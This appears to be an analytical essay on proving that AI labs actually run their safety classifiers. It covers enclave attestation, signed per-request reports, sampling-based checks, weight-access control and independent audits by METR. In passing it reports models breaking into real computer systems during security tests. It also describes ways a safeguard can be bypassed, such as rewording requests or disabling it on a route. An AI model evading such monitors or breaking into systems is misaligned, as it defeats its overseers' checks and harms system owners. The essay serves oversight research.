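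MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that researchers can inspect each release on a Mac, run it in a simulated server and check the log's consistency. Apple has published the source code of only some components, so researchers have to examine the rest as finished programs. Logged software can also contain mistakes. Apple pays up to $1 million for reports of the most serious ones, according to AppleInsider.

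Two more of Apple's rules would matter for safeguards. The first is that staff must have no way to load extra software onto a running server, even to fix an outage. A lab would similarly need a server that gives no one a way to turn off the classifier while the server is running. The second is that an attacker must be unable to single out one user's data, for example by steering that user to a compromised server. The lab would likewise have to be unable to send an inspector's requests to servers with the classifier and everyone else's to servers without it.

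Other companies use the same approach to protect customers' data. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a service that lets customers check a server's attestation before they send it anything. Google Cloud is working with Apple to extend Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using enclaves from Intel and Nvidia, so users there will have to trust more companies. *OpenPcc* (2026) says Google's own system, Private AI Compute, is difficult for outsiders to verify, and proposes an open design that runs on ordinary enclaves.

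### Four claims about a safeguard

An iPhone's owner wants the server to pass the check, and the phone protects them by sending data only to servers that pass. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon would prefer a server without a classifier and wouldn't report one. The check therefore has to protect people outside the conversation, and a regulator can't rely on users to carry it out.

A lab that says it has a safeguard could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

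| Claim | What can support it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard exists | Published code, or a hash of secret code that a trusted reviewer has read | The lab never runs it |
| It ran on this request | A signed enclave report for the request, or a zero-knowledge proof | The lab skips it on other requests |
| It runs on every request | Control over which programs can load the model, a list of every route to it, and random checks | Someone uses a copy of the model or a route that isn't on the list |
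| It works | Attacks by skilled testers, measured error rates, and judgement about what is dangerous | Someone finds an attack that the testers didn't try |

Refusal training is easier to prove in use than a classifier because it is part of the weights. A proof that the committed model gave a reply, like those FlashProve produces, also shows that the refusal-trained weights were in use. The operator can still weaken a model's refusals with instructions placed before the user's message, so the proof should cover those instructions too.

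If the safeguard is a classifier, the lab has to show which one it used, what score counts as dangerous, and that both the prompt and the reply went through it. The lab also has to show that the server acted on the result, because otherwise a program that runs the classifier and ignores its output would pass.

### A signed report for each reply

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that proves a safeguard ran on a particular request. The developer's AI agent stays secret, but the safeguard and the program around it are public. That program runs in an enclave and handles everything that goes into or comes out of the agent. For a request x and a reply r, the enclave signs its own measurement together with

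d = H(x, r)

The user recomputes the hash and compares the measurement with that of the public code. If both match, the reply came from a program that includes the safeguard. The team tried changing a line of the safeguard's code, a byte of the signed report and the text of the reply, and the check detected every change.

The system was tested on Amazon's enclaves with two safeguards: Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, and Loki, which checks facts by searching the web.

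| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 seconds | 0.55 seconds | 30% |
| Writing the reply, with Llama Guard | 2.05 seconds | 2.83 seconds | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 16.0 seconds | 20.4 seconds | 28% |
| Writing the reply, with Loki | 1.93 seconds | 2.41 seconds | 25% |

Signing a report took another tenth of a second, and checking one took five milliseconds. The enclave needed a larger machine, which cost 18.5 times as much (19 cents an hour instead of one cent). That ratio is little help in estimating a lab's costs, because neither machine ran a language model. The agent's model and Llama Guard ran on outside companies' servers, which the enclave contacted over the internet.

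This also limits the guarantee, because the signed report shows that the program requested a verdict from Llama Guard, but the outside company could have used a different model to produce it. A lab could avoid this by running the classifier on a GPU inside the protected area, or by proving the classifier's output in zero knowledge. A classifier is usually much smaller than the model it protects, so proving its output should take less computing than proving that model's reply.

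Jin, Duan and colleagues also warn that if a safeguard's code is public, a malicious developer can study it and design an agent that gets past the safeguard. Labs have a reason to keep their classifiers secret, since attackers could otherwise practise evading them on their own computers. A secret classifier would need a trusted reviewer, as a secret test program does.

### Spot checks with AFTUNE

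A lab may not want to run its whole service in enclaves. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, which lets the model run on ordinary hardware and uses an enclave only to check samples afterwards. It works for both fine-tuning and answering requests.

AFTUNE divides the model's layers into blocks. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights has 32 layers, which make eight blocks of four. For each request, the provider saves the numbers that pass from one block to the next and sends hashes of them to the customer. The customer later picks a block. An enclave loads only that block's four layers, confirms that the saved numbers match the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results. Because the enclave never holds the whole model, 16 GB of memory was enough in the tests.

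Recording added 4 to 15% to the time per request on two language models with 8 and 14 billion weights. Each request needed 0.8 to 3.8 MB of storage, so a million requests would fill about one to four terabytes. The requests were short, taking about a third of a second each, and long replies would presumably need more storage.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues designed AFTUNE for customers who suspect their provider of using a cheaper model, but a regulator could also use it to check a classifier. Suppose a lab commits to a log of its requests but skips the classifier on 2% of them. If the regulator picks 200 requests at random and asks for one block of the classifier's calculation from each, there is a 98% chance that at least one block will be missing. Checking one block of the smaller Llama model took 6 to 13 seconds, so 200 checks would take about 20 to 40 minutes in one enclave.

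AFTUNE could also show that a lab carried out its refusal training. The regulator and the lab would agree on the training examples, and the lab would record the fine-tuning in the same way. In the tests, this recording made training 11 to 36% slower. If the lab skipped a quarter of the steps, checking 5% of the blocks would have an 87% chance of detecting it. Small changes are much harder to catch. If someone alters a tenth of the weights in a single step, checking half the blocks finds the change only 50% of the time.

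AFTUNE also has to allow for rounding differences between the original chip and the enclave. With bfloat16, a 16-bit number format widely used for language models, this allowance is large enough to hide a deliberate change to the model's answer. Jin, Zhang and colleagues therefore call for at least 32-bit numbers when checking replies. These take twice the memory, which the overheads above probably don't include, since the tests used 16-bit numbers by default.

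### Covering every request

Signed reports and spot checks cover only the requests that the regulator knows about. A better approach would be to make the model unusable without its safeguard. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes a way to control which programs can read a model's weights. The paper is about keeping weights and customers' data secret, but a lab could adapt its method for safeguards. As in Attestable Audits, the weights stay encrypted until an enclave has shown which software it is running. Here, a separate key service holds the decryption key and releases it only to enclaves whose measurement is on an approved list. Each enclave runs a loader, a program that works with any model of the right type.

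If every loader on the approved list contains the classifier, no server can get the weights without running the classifier. The loader holds no secrets, so anyone could read its code and rebuild it to check the measurement. Running a lab's ordinary serving software this way has become easier. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that early enclaves needed specially written programs, but newer ones can protect a whole virtual machine.

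The lab can still get around this if it controls the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker with an administrator's account could get the key by making a simple change to the service's rules. The lab's own administrators could make the same change and approve a loader without a classifier. A public, append-only log of approved loaders would expose this, as long as the key service could release keys only to loaders in the log.

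A lab usually also has unencrypted weights left over from training. For the most dangerous models, the paper suggests destroying them or training inside an enclave, so that even the lab has no direct access. Losing that access would be a big sacrifice for a company whose researchers experiment on its models every day. Until a lab takes one of these steps, it can prove that its approved servers use the safeguard but not that every copy of the model does.

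Safeguards can be off for an entire access route without the developer noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one such gap, which Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

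During those eleven months, Anthropic could truthfully have shown that the classifier existed and that it ran on a given customer's request. Attestation might not have revealed the problem even on the contractors' servers, because a measurement covers the program but not necessarily the settings it receives later. To reveal the problem, the signed report would need to include those settings. A reviewer who read the code could also have noticed such a setting and asked who was using it.

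Anthropic later had a Claude model scan everything people had typed on these platforms. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, the company concluded there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

### Whether the safeguard works

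In the tests by Jin, Duan and colleagues, Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was harmless. Every one of those mistakes could have come with a valid signed report. If someone rewords a request five times and the classifier has a 54% chance of catching each version independently, there is a 95% chance that at least one gets through. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker can learn from each failure. (The test content was toxic chat, so the figures don't show how well a specialised classifier would block questions about weapons.)

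A lab could prove such an error rate, but the rate would cover only what the testers tried, as would a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge. So outside experts have to keep attacking the safeguard, and the lab has to show that it fixes the flaws they find.

Someone also has to decide which mistakes are acceptable. A question about how a virus spreads could come from a nurse or a terrorist, and a stricter classifier blocks more questions from both. The right setting depends on how much harm the information could do and how easily people can find it elsewhere, neither of which can be determined by cryptography.

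### Giving an auditor access

An auditor inside the company can look for problems that no claim covers. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and the companies that make them, reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based on the internal version, which contains material that Anthropic withheld from the public. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low, mainly because the models have limited capabilities.

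Examples in the withheld material led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A monitoring program may work as designed and still leave some activity uncovered. Anthropic could have truthfully attested that the program was running, but this would have given METR no reason to change its mind. A reviewer who reads an unexpected example can ask a new question, instead of being limited to the one that someone chose beforehand for a proof.

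When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. Later, in May, METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review of another Anthropic report because it expected the company to revise the public text.

Preparing material for an outside reviewer can also turn up problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering material for METR then came across transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

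### Whose permission the auditor needs

METR had this access because Anthropic agreed to it. Anthropic could have removed any passage from the October review or stopped its publication, though it did neither. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic has since given six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team has, and can't veto the publication of their risk analysis.

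A developer can still remove confidential details from an outside assessor's report. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions. Readers can't check how METR reached those conclusions, whereas anyone with the right software can check a zero-knowledge proof.

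In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the company and keeps its access only as long as Anthropic allows. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. METR was not paid for its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic could review and edit the text (METR, 2026).

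Gyges is right that a voluntary arrangement gives METR no power to insist, but METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits and give auditors a legal right to the evidence they need, but the law's ban on financial interests won't prevent friendships between auditors and lab staff.

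Labs and regulators also have to agree on what to prove. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make standardised claims about safety that someone could clearly verify or refute. An auditor with wide access can help write such claims. For example, if an auditor had found the contractor platforms, the lab could have added them to a list of routes that must produce signed reports with the classifier's settings. A regulator could then check every day that the classifier was still on, without keeping the auditor on site.
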